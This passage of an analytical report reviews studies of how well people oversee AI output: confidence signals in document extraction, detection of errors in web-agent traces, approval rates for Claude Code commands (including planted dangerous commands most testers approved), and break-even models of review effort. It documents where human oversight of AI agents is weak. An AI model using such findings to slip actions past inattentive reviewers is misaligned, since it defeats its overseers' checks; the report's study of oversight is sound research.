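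| | Plain | Governed | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | none stated | 0.629 | 0.653 |
| Review share, threshold set in advance | 100% | 48.8% | 43.5% |
| Cases in which errors stayed within 1% | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Review share, threshold set with hindsight | 37.5% | 40.0% | 47.0% |
| Running time | 9.7 s | 11.9 s | 22.1 s |

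Choosing the confidence threshold after the errors are known usually understates the review work. If the least confident 40% of a batch happens to contain nearly all its errors, a reviewer using hindsight would stop there, but the next batch may have an error just above that point. For the governed tool, setting the threshold in advance raised the review share from 40% to 49%. For the verified tool, it lowered the share, probably because the threshold was too low, which reduced the reading but let too many errors through.

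The governed tool was no more accurate than the plain one, so the saving came from the signals Ahuja required it to give. But some of that saving comes from Ahuja's method, which counted the plain tool as needing full review even for fixed-field extraction, where every model got every field right. An office that had checked several hundred such fields without finding an error could reasonably stop reading them, even without a confidence figure.

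The confidence signal was also weak, with an AUROC on summaries of 0.520, barely better than chance. Under the bell curves assumed earlier, a reviewer with a signal whose AUROC was 0.629 would have to read about two thirds of the output to cut errors from 5.2% to 1%. The actual share was lower, probably because some workflows had hardly any errors to find.

A successful demonstration was a poor predictor of how much checking a tool would need. Of the 72 combinations of workflow, model and configuration, 57 got a case entirely right in a single run, but only 32 met Ahuja's standards for regular use, which covered accuracy, repeatability, citations and confidence.

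This is a modest study by one author. Four of the six workflows used synthetic documents, which are cleaner than real ones. One answer key was wrong, so Ahuja at first marked two models down for correct answers. Most importantly, no person reviewed the output. The review shares assume that a reviewer corrects every error they read, but Ahuja did not measure how long the review would take or what share of errors a reviewer would catch.

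### Reading an agent's record of its work

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) measured error detection in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and records its steps in a trace, with summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, people gave the agent tasks and checked the results. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Many participants found the trace long and repetitive.

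The second study tested three shorter ways to present finished work. People correctly judged 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Reviewing with the checklist also took the longest, at about nine minutes per wrong answer. The study used different tasks for each format, which may explain part of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

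The researchers then built an interface that linked the checklist to the full trace and compared it with the original on answers from GPT-5. The counts in the table are calculated from their published averages.

| | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
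| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors about 15% faster with the new interface, though with so few participants the difference could be chance. They didn't find more errors, and they were more confident when they missed one. That confidence could do harm in an office, because it gives a reviewer less reason to ask a colleague for a second look.

The detection rate of 54% may be higher than in everyday use. Many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, and several said they wouldn't normally put in that much effort. Participants also tended to check the parts where a mistake would be obvious, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

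Participants changed their minds about what they wanted after seeing results, and one accepted five of six recipes as good enough. Because this kind of reviewing has little to do with errors, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect people to keep doing it even as models improve.

### Editing drafts that are better than the editor's own work

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) measured the quality of finished work across 13 models of different strengths. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, some alone and the others with one of the models. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. The table covers the analysis and writing tasks, for which Merali also graded answers the models produced alone.

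| | Without a person | With a person |
|---|---|---|
| No model | – | 3.5 |
| Weaker models | 3.3 to 3.7 | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models | 5 to just over 6 | about 4.3 |

Across all tasks, each year of model progress cut the time people took by about 8%. The average grade for the work they did with a model stayed near 4.35, regardless of how much computing power had gone into training the model.

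Merali concludes that people improve weak drafts and bring strong ones down toward their own standard. Another possible explanation is that participants had a chatbot rather than a finished draft, and those who gave it poor instructions may never have seen an answer worth a 6. Anyone who did get a good answer had a reason to keep it, because a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay from $15 to $30.

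If Merali is right, people reviewing a strong model's draft should look for specific faults and leave the rest alone, because rewriting takes time and may make the draft worse. But these grades don't show that drafts from strong models need no review, because an average of 6 could include a few reports with a serious error. The tasks were also short, averaging about 26 minutes, and the models had little access to tools.

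People can improve a model's work when they have a well-defined decision to make. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out complete social-science projects. When the model ran every stage, 72 of 100 projects had a critical failure. That fell to 16 of 100 when fixed code handled the data and statistics and a person had to approve the research question, the method and publication. A smaller test suggested that the code and the approvals each helped. The researchers didn't record how long the approvals took, so the study doesn't show how much work the review required.

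### Less work needed or less work done

If reviewers spend less time on each draft, the language model may be making fewer errors or the reviewers may be checking less carefully. Lijo's mathematical model of checking shows why measuring review time isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

Suppose a draft contains at most one serious error, and a reviewer who looks for it takes κ minutes on average to find it. The chance of still having missed it after V minutes is e^(−V/κ), where e here is the mathematical constant 2.718. Catching the error saves h − k, the cost of an escaped error minus the cost of repairing it. Another minute of reading is worthwhile only while the chance that the draft still contains an undetected error is above

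q* = κ / (h − k)

If the model's error rate is q, the best reading time is κ · ln(q/q*), or zero if q is below q*. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and an escaped error wastes 600, so q* is about 0.85%.

| True error rate | Rate the reviewer believes | Reading time per draft | Detection rate | Errors escaped per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
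| 10% | 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 85 |

With the better model, the reviewer catches 15% of errors instead of 92%, but the same number of errors escape. This meets the break-even condition exactly, so the only benefit of the better model is saved time. A reviewer who wrongly believes that the model has improved saves the same amount of reading time but lets through ten times as many errors.

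The exact figures depend on how quickly people find errors, but Lijo proves that too much trust never makes checking slower or more thorough in any case. Lijo also tested this on an AI reviewer checking figures in company briefs. When told that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when it knew the true rate, and the share of briefs in which a wrong figure got through rose from zero to 22.5%. Human reviewers might react differently.

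*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject what an agent proposes. It also recommends planting proposals known to be bad and blocking the resulting actions, which would directly measure how often reviewers catch them.

### Approvals and interruptions in coding

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic has also published data on planted commands.

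In a study of 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage. Anthropic also used these results to argue for replacing the requests with an automated check. Even so, a refusal rate this low suggests that many approvals involve almost no review.

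Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully than commands, or plans may need changing more often, but the rejection rate can't distinguish between these explanations.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the figures behind the earlier finding that experienced users approve fewer steps but interrupt more. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose with experience from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic thinks users are moving from approving every step to intervening when necessary. But only 32% of the interruptions were to supply missing context or corrections, and another 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

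Data from Anthropic's staff are better evidence that less work was needed. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Inattention alone would not explain the higher success rate. However, these users are unusually expert, and Anthropic was measuring its own product.

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 agent sessions for *SWE-chat* from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. These developers were still doing a lot of oversight. They interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to its output in 45.7%, often by correcting it or reporting that something had failed.

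Users also handed over more of the work: the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code they kept rose from under 20% in February to over half recently. Users kept 65% of the agent's code in these sessions, compared with 56% when they wrote some of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues note that this could reflect better code or less scrutiny. Their security scan found about 3.2 times as many new vulnerabilities per line in the code written almost entirely by the agent as in the jointly written code, which gives some support to less scrutiny. But the two kinds of session may also have involved different kinds of project.

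### Time spent reviewing AI-written code

The evidence is mixed on whether people review AI-written code more or less than before. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in mid-2025 over half of merged pull requests by agents had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests by humans. They contrast this with a study by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be right if more pull requests get a reviewer but each reviewer looks less closely.

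Agents' pull requests get more independent review than human ones if the developer who ran the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. A recorded review may not involve a person. In projects with both kinds of pull request, Duma and colleagues found that AI tools were the only reviewers for 58% of the agents' reviewed pull requests and 53% of the human ones.

Company data suggest that review loads have grown. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites figures on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work. As teams went from low to high AI use, the median duration of a review rose by 441.5%, and merges without any review rose by 31.3%. Duration may include days when the code was waiting for a reviewer, so it doesn't measure hours of work. But the two increases together suggest that some teams couldn't keep up with reviews. DX's *AI-authored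 code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* reports that the median pull request grew from 44 lines to 72 between July 2025 and June 2026, which gives a reviewer 64% more to read.

Working time has become harder to measure reliably. METR (2026) had been timing developers with and without AI tools, but in February it called its newest data unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and those who ran several agents at once couldn't give dependable times for each task. METR still thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had in early 2025.

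### A break-even calculation with measured values

No study measured error rate, review share and detection rate together, but Ahuja reported the first two for the plain and governed tools. Per 1,000 elements, the plain tool made 38 errors and a reviewer had to read all 1,000. The governed tool made 52 errors, and the reviewer read 488 elements.

The other values have to be assumed. The calculation uses the 54% detection rate from Grunde-McLaughlin's study, although checking an agent's web research differs from checking fund documents. It also assumes that the unread elements contain 10 errors, the most Ahuja's tolerance allows, and that every element takes equally long to check.

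With the plain tool, the reviewer misses 46% of 38 errors, so about 17 escape. With the governed tool, the reviewer misses 46% of the 42 errors in the part they read, or about 19, and the 10 errors in the unread part also escape, for a total of about 29. The governed tool therefore fails the break-even condition, but it saves 512 checks. Dividing the checks saved by the number of extra escaped errors gives how many checks each escaped error must be worth for the two tools to be equally good, ignoring repairs. Lijo calls this the break-even defect cost.

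| Detection rate | Errors escaped, plain | Errors escaped, governed | Extra errors | Break-even cost of an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 17.4 | 29.3 | 11.8 | 43 checks |
| 80% | 7.6 | 18.4 | 10.8 | 47 checks |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 10 | 51 checks |

If a check takes one minute, the governed tool is the better choice when an escaped error does less harm than losing about 45 minutes of work. An error in an internal comparison of funds might meet that condition, but a wrong fee in a document for investors probably would not. The unmeasured detection rate has little effect on this threshold, and the assumed number of unread errors matters more. If there were 5 unread errors instead of 10, the threshold at 54% detection would rise to about 56 minutes.

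The reviewer could instead spend the saved time reading the doubtful half more carefully. They would have to catch 82% of the errors in that half to let through no more errors than with the plain tool. Under Lijo's model of checking, spending twice as long on each element would raise detection from 54% to about 80%, so the reviewer would let through nearly the same number of errors with either tool. Signals as weak as Ahuja's can save time or prevent errors, but they don't do both in this case.

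The plain and governed tools used the same models, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of a stronger model. OpenAI's tests on ChatGPT prompts did compare a stronger model, gpt-5-thinking, with an older one, o3. As calculated earlier, reviewers would have to catch 78% of o3's major errors to match gpt-5-thinking's unreviewed responses. If they caught 54%, o3's responses would still have more major errors than gpt-5-thinking's, even if reviewers caught none of the newer model's.
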